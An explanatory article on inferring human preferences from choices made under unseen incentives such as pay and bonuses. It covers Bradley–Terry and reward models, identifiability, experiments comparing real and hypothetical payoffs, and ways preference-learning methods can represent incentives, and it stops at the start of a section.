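# Learning Human Preferences from Choices Made Under Unknown Incentives

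## What can choices tell a learner, and where do incentives enter?

Preference learning means using records of people's choices to estimate what they want. These records, called choice data, show which option a person picked from those available. Economists use preference learning to forecast travel and spending, and AI developers use it to train language models (programs that produce text) on human judgments of their answers. Psychologists study how people do it informally when they guess each other's tastes. People often choose for pay or some other outside reward, which can change what they pick.

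In a hypothetical case, an annotator, a person who compares or rates AI outputs to produce training data, earns 30 cents per comparison. She is shown two answers to a question about a tax deadline. Answer A is long and correct. Answer B is short and confident but gives the wrong month. Checking both would take her two minutes, a rate of $9 an hour, while a glance takes twenty seconds, a rate of $54 an hour. She glances and picks B. The developer's file records "B over A", just as it would if she had read both answers slowly and liked B better. This kind of time pressure is common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

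### From choices to utilities

To infer preferences from such lines, a learner needs a model of how preferences produce choices, which it uses to reason back from choices to preferences. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If that box is also the only one with a cookie, she may not care about eggplant. A choice is good evidence for a preference when people with that preference would make it much more often than people in general. Someone who takes one piece of candy X over a bundle of four other candies probably likes X, but taking X plus three other candies over a single piece reveals almost nothing, since nearly anyone would do that. When Jern and colleagues had participants rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking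 for X, the rankings agreed with the predictions of a model of this kind. Pay can weaken the evidence in the same way as the three extra candies, by giving nearly anyone a reason to make the choice.

The usual model for choices between two options is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each option a number, its utility. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write the probability of choosing A over B as

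P(A over B) = L(u(A) − u(B)), where L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the utility of A minus the utility of B. If the utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A's utility is higher by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. The 27% of choices that go to B when A is ahead by 1 are decision noise, which is variation that differences in utility do not explain.

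Maximum-likelihood fitting goes in the other direction, from the recorded choices to the utilities that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A over B, the best-fitting difference in utility is ln(73/27), just under 1. With many options, the analyst fits all the differences together, and they add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the model predicts that 88% of annotators would pick A over C, even if nobody compared the two. An option that wins every comparison gets an infinite utility unless the analyst adds a penalty on large values. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts that statisticians have repeatedly proved that maximum likelihood recovers the true utilities when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. Incentives are one reason the data may not follow that model.

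Developers of language models fit the same formula with a neural network in place of a table of utilities. The result, called a reward model, is fitted to human comparisons and scores an AI system's outputs to help train it. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), the reward model is a language model whose word-producing layers are replaced with a layer that produces one number. Training then pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. The developer next trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score well, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Because the reward model also scores answers that nobody compared, any distortion in the comparisons can spread to new questions.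 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among the method's assumptions and notes that practice often violates them.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a sequence of actions, each of which changes what the person can do next. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced it as the problem of finding the reward function (a rule that assigns points to actions and situations) that explains observed optimal behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that it is close to the models economists use. In both, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows, and σ sets the amount of noise. With two actions and σ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q in place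 of u. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in overall route quality.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists treat the noise in people's choices as something the person sees and the analyst does not, while machine-learning researchers build in a direct preference for varied behaviour. An unrecorded bonus fits the economists' account in that the analyst cannot see it. But their formula also requires the unseen part to average zero for every option, and a bonus that always favours the same option does not meet that requirement.

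### Three places in the formula

The incentive context of a choice is the set of outside rewards and penalties in force when the person made it, such as pay, bonuses and checks on the work. The payment structure is the rule that turns work or choices into money, for example hourly pay or pay per item. Base utility, written u, is the value of an option to the person apart from any outside incentive. An incentive context that the learner never sees is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context. The incentive context can add value to an option, change how carefully the person chooses, or give the person a reason to report something other than their preference. All the numbers below are invented.

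Money that comes with an option enters as an added payment term:

P(A over B) = L(u(A) − u(B) + b × (m(A) − m(B))),

where m is the money that comes with each option and b is the utility of one cent. Fang and colleagues give the general form for any recorded feature of a comparison, of which home advantage in sport is a familiar case. Suppose the annotator's base utilities favour A by 1, and the form demands a written reason from anyone who picks the longer answer. Writing it takes a minute, worth 15 cents at her careful pace. If a cent is worth 0.1 to her, the payment term is −1.5, the total is −0.5, and the probability that she picks A falls from 73% to 38%. She still thinks A is the better answer. The flat 30 cents for the item, on the other hand, drops out of the formula, because she gets it whichever answer she clicks and only differences count. If pay per item affects her choice, it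 has to do so through what each click costs her in time or through the care she takes.

Care enters through the scale parameter, a number k that multiplies the utility difference:

P(A over B) = L(k × (u(A) − u(B))).

As k approaches zero, every option becomes equally likely, and as k grows without limit the best option always wins; the lecture slides of the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* derive both limits. (Rawat and Rust's σ divides where k multiplies, so a large σ is a small k.) If haste halves k, the 73% for A becomes 62%. An alternative is to suppose that the annotator answers a share q of the items without looking:

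P(A over B) = (1 − q) × L(u(A) − u(B)) + q/2.

With q at 0.47, this formula also gives 62%. The two formulas' predictions differ on easy pairs. When A leads by 4, the halved scale parameter predicts 88% for A and blind clicking predicts 76%. The blind-clicking prediction cannot exceed 76.5%, however much A improves. The halved scale parameter fits better if hurried people skim everything, and blind clicking fits better if they skip some items altogether. Under either formula, A is still more likely to be chosen than B, but a payment term can reverse that order.

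The annotator at the start doesn't fit either formula very well. A hurried reader who falls for a confident tone is judging by a different standard, not clicking at random, so an accurate model would need one set of utilities for when she reads and another for when she only glances. Fang and colleagues describe such models, which mix several Bradley–Terry models in fixed proportions. Blind clicking is the special case in which the utilities for a glance are all equal.

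A change in care also differs from a change in how much money matters. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, works through this distinction for travellers whose income affects their sensitivity either to cost alone or to everything. For the annotator, suppose she values a quality gap at 1 and each cent at 0.1, so the gap is worth 10 cents to her. If her care, k, halves, both values halve, to 0.5 and 0.05, and the gap is still worth 10 cents. If instead the weight she puts on money, b, doubles because her rent is due, the gap is worth 5 cents.

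The last possibility is that the annotator knows which answer she prefers and enters the other one. Let d be the share of items on which she enters whatever pays, and g the probability that A is what pays:

P(she enters A) = (1 − d) × L(u(A) − u(B)) + d × g.

If the developer pays a bonus for agreeing with the majority, and the annotator expects the majority to be fooled into choosing B, then g is 0, and with d at 0.4 the probability that she enters A is 44%. We could instead write the expected bonus as a payment term and the arithmetic would still work, but her choice means something different from a paid customer's. A customer who takes the worse coffee because it comes with a dollar does want the coffee and the dollar together, whereas an annotator who enters B to collect a bonus is saying B is better when she doesn't believe it.

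The reward need not be money. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport simply because their reports shape the resulting model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeler can expect a final model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other labelers report. According to *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), methods that maximise the total welfare of the groups supplying preferences tend not to be strategyproof when there are no payments. A group that values all possible outcomes equally, however, has nothing to gain by misreporting.

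So money can also help elicit honest answers. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) develops charges on labelers that make honest reporting always their best strategy, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that pay for truthful opinions when no correct answer is available to check them against. Some of those schemes pay for agreement, as did the bonus that went wrong above. That bonus failed because the annotator believed most of the others would get the answer wrong.

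### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if, with unlimited data, only one value would fit. Suppose someone learns that two unknown numbers add up to 10. The sum is identifiable, but the numbers could be 7 and 3 or 12 and −2, and learning the sum a thousand more times would not settle which. For the Bradley–Terry model, Fang and colleagues require that any two sets of utilities that produce the same choice probabilities be identical. The plain model does not meet this requirement, because adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between them, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. This failure is harmless, and analysts fix it by setting one utility to zero or making all the utilities sum to zero.

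Incentives are a bigger problem because they can make it impossible to tell which option a person prefers, even with unlimited data. In the example of the written reason, unlimited data would give the log-odds of A over B as exactly −0.5. That value fits a base difference of 1 with a payment term of −1.5, which would mean she prefers A. It also fits a base difference of −0.5 with no payment term, which would mean she prefers B.

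The scale parameter k creates the same problem, because choices determine only the product of k and the utility difference. If that product is 1, then k may be 1 and the difference 1, or k may be 0.5 and the difference 2. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) works out this ambiguity for the logistic model in general. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity when attention has a cost, since the data determine only the ratio of utility to that cost. One remedy it proposes is to express utility in known monetary units, but this is of little use to an analyst who does not know what the person stood to earn. Analysts commonly set k to 1, which is a convention about units. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's slides warn that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing", and the annotator did take some definite amount of care over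 her answer, even though the data cannot identify k.

Even more reward functions can fit the same behaviour when the data are sequences of actions. Ng and Russell already called this large set of reward functions the key issue. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states how large the set is. Every situation can be given an arbitrary number, and behaviour does not change if the reward of each action there is raised by that number and lowered by the discounted number expected for the next situation. No amount of data on that behaviour can rule out the altered rewards.

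Even an identifiable preference may be hard to learn from the data an analyst has. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) imagine a person who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. If the preference is continuous, the complete set of this person's choices among the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 would establish that they like 1 at least as much as 0. But for any finite number of those choices, some continuous preference fits them all and still ranks 0 above 1. Chambers and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that more is better, but even then they find utilities harder to determine than rankings.

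A second, different equation can identify two numbers that add up to 10. If the first number plus twice the second is 13, they must be 7 and 3. In Fang and colleagues' account, a recorded feature that varies from one comparison to the next plays the same role for choices. If a feature stays with an option every time, its effect can't be separated from that option's utility. A developer could therefore begin to separate the influence of money from the merits of the answers by showing annotators the same two answers under two known bonuses, provided that the larger bonus did not also make people read more carefully.

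## Do paid and unpaid choices differ, and which show what a person wants?

Economists and psychologists have long run experiments similar to showing annotators the same two answers under two different bonuses. They ask people the same question in different conditions, usually with real money at stake in one and none in the other. Pay changed people's answers a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Where it did change them, researchers disagree about which answers show what people want.

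### Gambles for real and imaginary money

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 students and business-school faculty a menu of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options had a 10% chance of paying the larger prize, and that chance rose by ten points a row until the larger prize was certain in the tenth. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take A in the first four rows and B in the other six. People who dislike risk switch later, so the number of times a person takes A, the safer option, measures their risk aversion. Afterward, the experimenters drew one row at random and played it for money.

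Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. Most participants filled in the larger menu twice, first for imaginary money and then for cash. At 90 times the original scale, A paid $180 or $144 and B paid $346.50 or $9. People chose much as they had for small sums when the money was imaginary, but they became far more cautious when it was cash. Of the 18 people who faced the largest prizes, 6 never chose an option that could pay only $9.

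The design had a flaw, which Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out in a comment on the study. The large cash menu always came after the small one, so some of the change could have come from the order. In their own experiment with tenfold prizes, people made 6.4 safe choices on average if they had already filled in the small menu and 6.0 if they had not, against 5.3 for the small menu itself. About a third of the apparent effect was therefore due to order. In a reply with the same main title, Holt and Laury reported a new experiment from 2004, in which 168 of the students filled in only one menu each. The effect of cash was still there:

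| Average number of safe choices | 2002, imaginary | 2002, cash | 2004, imaginary | 2004, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | not run | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 | not run | not run |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 | not run | not run |

Real payment made almost no difference with the original prizes of at most $3.85, and mattered only when the prizes were large.

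The cash mainly changed how much the options were worth to people, which is the first of the three ways an incentive can act. Greater care alone can't explain the result, because a change in the scale parameter never reverses which of two options a person is more likely to pick. In the sixth row at 20 times the original scale, A offered $40 or $32 and B offered $77 or $2, each with a 60% chance of the better prize. Holt and Laury's counts imply that about 40% of people took A when the money was imaginary and about 62% when it was real, assuming each person switched only once. People also took a little more care. When the money was imaginary, between 8% and 10% of participants went back to A after choosing B, compared with about 5.5% for the two largest cash menus.

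Holt and Laury also fitted a model that allows for noise to the cash choices. In this model, the log-odds of taking A equal the difference between the logarithms of the two options' utilities, multiplied by a scale parameter of about 7.5. They measured risk aversion with a number that is 0 for someone who ignores risk and 0.5 for someone who is indifferent between a sure $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If that number were the same at all stakes, the model would predict the same choices on every menu. In the fitted model, it rises from about 0.3 for a prize of $2 to 0.6 for $40 and 1.2 for $180. An analyst who measured risk aversion with small sums would therefore underestimate how cautious the same people are with a few hundred dollars, and asking them to imagine the larger sum wouldn't fix this.

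Choices with imaginary payoffs can also suggest a preference that choices with real money do not confirm. Laury compared gambles over gains with gambles over losses. With imaginary payoffs, more than half of the people who avoided risk with gains sought it with losses, but with real payoffs the most common pattern was to avoid risk in both. Multiplying the payoffs by 15 made this switch less common, even when they were imaginary.

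### More time, same mistakes

Economists often suspect that people make mistakes in experiments because the stakes are too low. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat payment, then two questions of a different kind with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was about $1.30 for half of the students and about $130 for the rest. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

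The researchers chose problems that people reliably get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. In another, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cases but also comes out positive for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most people give a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is.

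Students took 39% longer with the large bonus than with the small one. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48% on questions like the bat and ball, but there was no statistically clear improvement on any other task. For the cancer question and a similar one about car accidents, given in percentages, accuracy went from 11% to about 8%, a difference that chance could easily produce. An arbitrary number that students had just seen still influenced their estimates of unrelated quantities, with each extra point in the number raising the estimate by about half a point, whatever the bonus. Enke and colleagues had also asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics for forecasts. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by a quarter between no bonus and the small one, and by another quarter between the small bonus and the large one.

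Here the incentive acted in the second of the three ways, by increasing care, but the extra care helped little. An additional minute on a problem was associated with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of solving it, so response times would have been a poor guide to which answers to trust. Enke and colleagues suggest that people mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which more effort does not easily supply. If people who take their time still apply the wrong standard, representing their care with a larger scale parameter makes the model give more weight to their mistakes.

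Compared with the flat payment, the small bonus didn't change response times and didn't change accuracy much. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two bonuses because the questions without a bonus always came first. All of these problems have a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a month's income would change what people like.

### What people say they would pay

For tastes, the most common test compares the price people say they would pay with the price they do pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both for the same product, with more than 20,000 observations of each kind. On average, the hypothetical price was 21% above the real one. The gap was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, the kind people search hardest for before buying.

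The size of the overstatement also depended on how the researchers asked. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that an indirect method overstated real prices by about 10 percentage points more than asking people directly what they would pay. In the indirect method, people choose among several products that differ in price and other features, and researchers work out the price from those choices. The finding is contrary to many marketing textbooks, which recommend the indirect method because it is more like shopping. The result is awkward for a learner because the indirect method is a form of preference learning from choice data.

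An obvious explanation is that people give imaginary money less weight because they lose nothing by spending it. In the earlier invented numbers, an improvement with a utility of 1 is worth 10 cents because each real cent counts for 0.1. If an imaginary cent counts for only 0.083, the improvement appears to be worth 12 cents, and that increase is close to the average gap. The same gap would appear if people cared about money as much as ever but exaggerated how much they wanted the product, so the two prices alone can't settle which explanation is true.

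Third, people may have reasons to misreport. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that a shopper who suspects her answer will influence future prices may answer strategically. She would presumably name a low figure to keep prices down, so this motive can't explain an average gap in the other direction, though it may reduce that gap.

### The case for real consequences

Experimental economists conclude from such gaps that a choice reveals a preference only if the person has to live with the result, and economics journals generally expect experiments to pay people according to their decisions. Psychologists have been more willing to rely on imaginary choices. Kahneman and Tversky defended this in 1979, arguing that people often know how they would act and have no special reason to hide it. Holt and Laury dispute the first assumption, citing their own results, in which participants did not foresee how cautious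 they would be with real money.

Paying people does not ensure honest answers, because the payment rule can reward a false one. Economists therefore look for incentive-compatible rules, under which a person does best by answering honestly. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure gives a single bidder the same incentive. She names the most she would pay for an item, and then the experimenter draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the item at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

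Suppose a chocolate bar is worth $2.00 to her and the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4. If she bids $2.00 and the price is $1.40, she buys the bar and gains 60 cents. If she had bid $1.00 in the hope of a bargain, she would have missed that purchase, and at any price below $1.00 she would have paid the same with either bid. If she bids $3.00 and the price is $2.60, she has to pay 60 cents more than the bar is worth to her. No other bid does better on average than $2.00.

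But other bids do only slightly worse. In this example, bidding a dollar too high costs her 12.5 cents on average, and bidding 25 cents too high costs less than one cent. Harrison made this objection to BDM in 1992. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) collects others. The range of possible prices influences what people bid. Some people treat the procedure as an ordinary auction and bid less than the item is worth to them, although they gain nothing by doing so. Others may bid what the item costs in a shop. A bid of zero is also ambiguous, because the bidder could be indifferent to the food or could dislike it enough to refuse it as a gift.

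Hascher and colleagues compared BDM with two simpler methods. They asked people to value snack foods on a scale from 0 to 4 and then to choose between pairs of the same foods, knowing that they might receive one of the foods they chose. One group gave liking ratings with nothing at stake. A second group gave the same ratings but knew that the experimenters might draw two foods at random and hand over the one with the higher rating, which makes honest rating the best strategy. A third group made BDM bids in dollars. The test was how often a person's later choice went to the food that she had valued more highly, with ties counted as right or wrong at random:

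| Choices predicted correctly | Unpaid ratings | Paid ratings | BDM bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 144 foods | 78.4% | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| Online, 80 foods | 73.6% | 73.2% | 71.3% |

Paying for the ratings did not improve them, and the bids did worse than both kinds of rating, clearly in the laboratory and only slightly online. Lack of effort probably does not explain the bids' poor results, since people spent longer on them. Hascher and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the dollar scale. The average laboratory bid was only $1.09, so many foods were within a few cents of each other, and a small change in a bid could reverse their order. When the researchers left out pairs whose values were within 0.5 of each other, the laboratory figures rose to 84.9%, 83.9% and 82.4%, and the differences between methods were no longer significant.

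The stakes in this BDM task were also tiny. In the laboratory, the experimenters used the valuation task for payment only half the time, and then they counted the bid on only one of the 144 foods. By the arithmetic above, bidding a dollar too much on one food cost the bidder less than a twentieth of a cent on average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people bid on a car or a house.

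BDM bids do carry some information about preferences. Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, had 24 people choose repeatedly between combinations of two milkshakes, one rich in fat and one rich in sugar. On average, after one in every five choices, participants received the chosen milkshakes straight into their mouths. The researchers used the choices to work out how much of one milkshake each person would give up for more of the other. Participants' separate BDM bids for the combinations correlated with the preferences inferred from their choices.

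Unpaid ratings can succeed despite the 21% gap because overstating every price by the same percentage doesn't change the order of the products. It does distort comparisons with money. Someone who values a snack at $1.00 would report $1.21, and so would say she prefers the snack to $1.10 in cash. The gap is also larger for expensive goods, so even the order may be wrong when a list contains both cheap and expensive items. Unpaid ratings can be enough for a learner that only has to predict which snack a person prefers, but not for one that has to forecast sales at a given price.

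The effect of real payment also varies across other kinds of choice. According to research that Hascher and colleagues review, it makes people more spiteful and less egalitarian when they divide money with others, but has little effect on how they choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later.

### When pay displaces the motive

Psychologists who study motivation raise a more basic objection, that paying people may weaken their interest in a task or their sense of duty to do it. If it does, their paid behaviour shows a different preference from the one the researcher set out to measure.

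In the best-known experiment on this, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*) gave students in Haifa questions from an IQ test. All the students received a fixed fee of about $17, and some groups also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The lowest rate added only about 70 cents. Among the groups paid per answer, higher pay went with better performance, but students on the lowest rate did worse than those who got only the fixed fee.

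According to Dessi and Rustichini (2011), Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that participants treat the payment rule as a signal of the activity's purpose. With a fixed fee, a student may feel that she has agreed to do her best. If she earns a few cents per answer, she may decide that an answer is worth only that much. The formulas in the previous section don't cover this case, because the payment changes the base utility of the task.

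An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for a learner. A volunteer decides whether to label one more item or stop. Without pay, going on has a utility of 1 to her, so she continues 73% of the time. Any pay at all spoils the feeling of helping and reduces that utility to 0, while each cent adds 0.1. At 5 cents an item, her total utility is 0.5 and she continues 62% of the time. At 20 cents, it is 2 and she continues 88% of the time. An analyst who sees only the two paid conditions will correctly work out that a cent is worth 0.1 to her, then subtract the payment and conclude that she has no interest in the work for its own sake. Comparing two known bonuses, the remedy suggested in the previous section, recovers how she feels about the task when she is paid, but only an unpaid condition would reveal that she enjoyed the work before pay was introduced.

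How often this happens is uncertain. Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis of the Haifa data in which students on the same pay differed from each other as much as the groups did. The median student got 24 answers right at a tenth of a shekel and 37 at one shekel, but the middle half of the one-shekel group ranged from 28 to 41. With differences in ability this large, an unlucky division of students could account for part of a gap between two groups.

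A much larger study, DellaVigna and Pope's *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), did not find the effect. It compared eighteen ways of motivating people to do a dull key-pressing task on a computer. A rate of one cent raised performance by 33% over no piece rate, and ten cents raised it by another 7%. Even a tenth of a cent, a rate that might have insulted people, raised performance by 24%. However, pressing keys differs from taking an intelligence test, and people who do it for an online fee may have had little enthusiasm for a piece rate to reduce.

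That last possibility has some support. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* describes an experiment that measured people's motivation before, during and after a period of pay. A small incentive worked as well as a large one while the pay lasted. The large incentive strongly reduced the later motivation of people who had been keen at the start, but neither incentive did so for the others. If this holds more widely, a learner would misjudge the preferences of keen workers but not those of bored workers who received the same payment. An average over the two groups could look unaffected even though pay had changed the people with the strongest preferences.

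Economists and psychologists are therefore often talking about different tasks. The economists' evidence is strongest when people are choosing money or a product, since an imaginary purchase leaves out the cost, while the psychologists' case is strongest when pay is added to an activity that people would do anyway. For example, paying someone the prize from a lottery she chose gives her the option she was asked about, whereas paying her to answer test questions adds a separate incentive.

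### What follows when the choices disagree

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for cases in which a person's choices change with the conditions. They separate the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that an outside evaluator considers irrelevant to how good the options are. The order in which a form lists the options is one example. Under their rule, x is unambiguously better than y for a person if she never picks y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If she picks x under one condition and y under another, the rule leaves the two unranked. An evaluator may first discard some of the choices, but only with evidence for doing so, such as evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

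Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, also economists, developed a method in 2020 for studying a whole population. They assume that people who choose the same option under both conditions prefer that option. They also assume that the condition does not change what people prefer, that the groups facing each condition are alike, and that the condition pushes choices in only one direction. An analyst can then use the share of people choosing each option under the two conditions to work out how many people are consistent and what those people prefer. People who switch could prefer either option, so these shares alone do not show their preferences. To narrow down those preferences, Goldin and Reck suggest using what the analyst knows about who switches, or finding something that makes people more consistent without changing what they want.

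In the sixth row of Holt and Laury's menu, about 40% of people took the safe lottery when the money was imaginary and about 62% did when it was real. If real money pushes people only towards safety, 40% would take the safe lottery either way, 38% would take the risky one either way, and 22% would switch from risky to safe. Among the 78% who are consistent, 51% (40 out of 78) prefer the safe lottery. In the whole population, the share who prefer it is between 40% and 62%, depending on what the switchers prefer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule also leaves the two lotteries unranked for each person who switches.

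These data violate the assumption that cash never makes people less cautious. Of the 93 people who filled in both versions of the menu at this scale, 44 were more cautious with cash, 42 did not change, and 7 were less cautious. If as many as 7 in 93 people switched from safe to risky in this row, the possible range widens to between 32% and 70%. The analyst can then no longer learn much from the method about which lottery most people prefer.

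The last row of the menu shows why an evaluator might want to discard some choices. It offered a certain $40 or a certain $77. Two people took the $40 when the money was imaginary, but nobody did when it was real. Suppose one of those two people also filled in the cash menu and took the $77. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, her conflicting choices would mean that $77 is not unambiguously better for her than $40. Any sensible evaluator would discard the imaginary choice as a mistake. The case for discarding imaginary choices is weaker in the sixth row, because plenty of careful people would take the risky lottery there.

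An experimental economist could object that neither method should treat the imaginary choices as choices between lotteries. Neither answer led to a prize, so participants were only choosing between two marks on a sheet of paper. On this view, the 40% is the participants' forecast of what they would do, the cash choices show that many of them forecast wrongly, and the figure to use is 62%. This seems the better reading for a purchase or a gamble. But a researcher using the Haifa students' results to learn how hard people try when nobody pays them per answer would have to discard the paid results instead. Neither method determines which conditions are irrelevant, so the evaluator has to decide that first.

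Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on how machines could learn human values, uses three sales of chocolate to explain how hard it can be to tell which choices show what a person wants. In the first sale, buyers think about the last two digits of their social security number before they name a price, and those with high digits offer more. In the second, one seller is polite and another is very rude, and buyers offer the rude one less. In the third, one batch of chocolate is delicious and the other is disgusting. Suppose a buyer in each sale offers $5 in one condition and $3 in the other (the prices are invented). In all three records, one detail changed and the offer fell by $2, so a model with a term for that detail would fit them equally well.

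Yet almost everyone would call the effect of the taste a preference and the effect of the digits a bias, since nobody claims to value paying a price close to a number they have just thought of. People would disagree about the rude seller, because the chocolate is the same but a customer may reasonably care how the seller treats her.

The result of Bernheim and Rangel's rule depends on how the evaluator classifies the detail. If the digits are an ancillary condition, the chocolate is unambiguously better for this buyer than any sum below $3 and worse than any sum above $5, but the rule does not rank it against sums in between. If the taste belongs to the option, there are two products, one worth $5 to her and the other $3, with no ambiguity. Either analysis is possible for the rude seller, and observing more sales would not show which is right.

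Armstrong suggests adding assumptions from outside the choice data, based on how people understand themselves and each other. He finds it encouraging that people mostly agree about when someone is being irrational, though they argue about the cases in between. Pay can be part of the preference being measured, an irrelevant influence on the choice, or something in between. A company that wants to know which jobs people will accept should count the wage as part of the job, just as a buyer counts taste when choosing chocolate. A developer who wants to know which of two answers is better should treat a bonus for picking one of them as irrelevant, like the digits of a social security number, even if the annotator was right to want the money.

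## How do preference-learning methods represent incentives?

A learning method has to handle incentives somehow, even if only by leaving them out, whether they are part of a preference or distort it. To compare the ways of doing this, suppose a developer shows the same two answers to 200 annotators. A hundred of them use a plain form, and 73 pick A, the longer answer. The other hundred use the form described earlier, which requires a written reason from anyone who picks the longer answer, and only 38 pick A. The log-odds of picking A are about 1 on the plain form and about -0.5 on the form that requires a reason.

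| Treatment of the incentive | Probability of picking A over B | Data needed besides the choices | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | L(u(A) − u(B)) | None | One score per answer |
| Put it in the scale parameter | L(k × (u(A) − u(B))) | Which choices share a k | One score per answer, one k per batch |
| Give payment a coefficient | L(u(A) − u(B) + b × (m(A) − m(B))) | The money that comes with each option | Scores, and the utility of a cent |
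| Make the condition an input | L(u(A, c) − u(B, c)) | A label or description, c, of the condition | One score per answer and condition |
| Treat the condition as unknown | The average of P(A over B) across unseen conditions z | None | A range of scores per answer, or several sets of scores |

### Leaving the incentive out

To train a standard reward model, the developer assigns each comparison a penalty of −ln L(u(picked) − u(rejected)) and adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty. If the model currently scores A one point above B, an annotator who picks A adds 0.31 to the total, and one who picks B adds 1.31.

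Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the method assumes a fixed probability of choosing one answer over the other in each pair, so the form an annotator used cannot affect that probability. In the invented data, 111 of the 200 annotators picked A, so the total penalty is smallest when A's score is 0.22 higher. That difference implies that 55.5% of annotators pick A, which is wrong for both forms. When a dataset contains many answers and mixed conditions, the fitted scores rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

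### Treating the incentive as a change in care

A developer who suspects that some payment structures make people careless can let the scale parameter, k, vary. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes this parameter as the confidence in the preference labels. A single k for the whole dataset only changes the units of utility, so the method needs a separate k for each batch, annotator or rate of pay.

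Suppose careful annotators choose with log-odds of 1 on one pair of answers and 2 on another, and hurried annotators choose with log-odds of 0.5 and 1 on the same pairs. The hurried group's k is then half the careful group's. The data determine only this ratio, and only because both groups judged the same pairs. During fitting, a comparison with half the k has half the influence on the scores for the same size of error, so the method automatically relies less on hurried work.

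The method assumes that an incentive never reverses which answer is more likely to win, but the demanding form does. The best fit the method allows sets k to zero for that form, which treats its hundred choices as coin flips. A's lead stays at 1, and the model predicts that 50% of people using the demanding form will pick A, although only 38% did.

Ranking A higher looks right, but that result depends on the sizes of the two batches. If 500 annotators had used the demanding form and only 100 the plain one, with the same choice rates on each, the best fit would have treated choices on the plain form as coin flips and ranked B higher.

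### Giving payment its own coefficient

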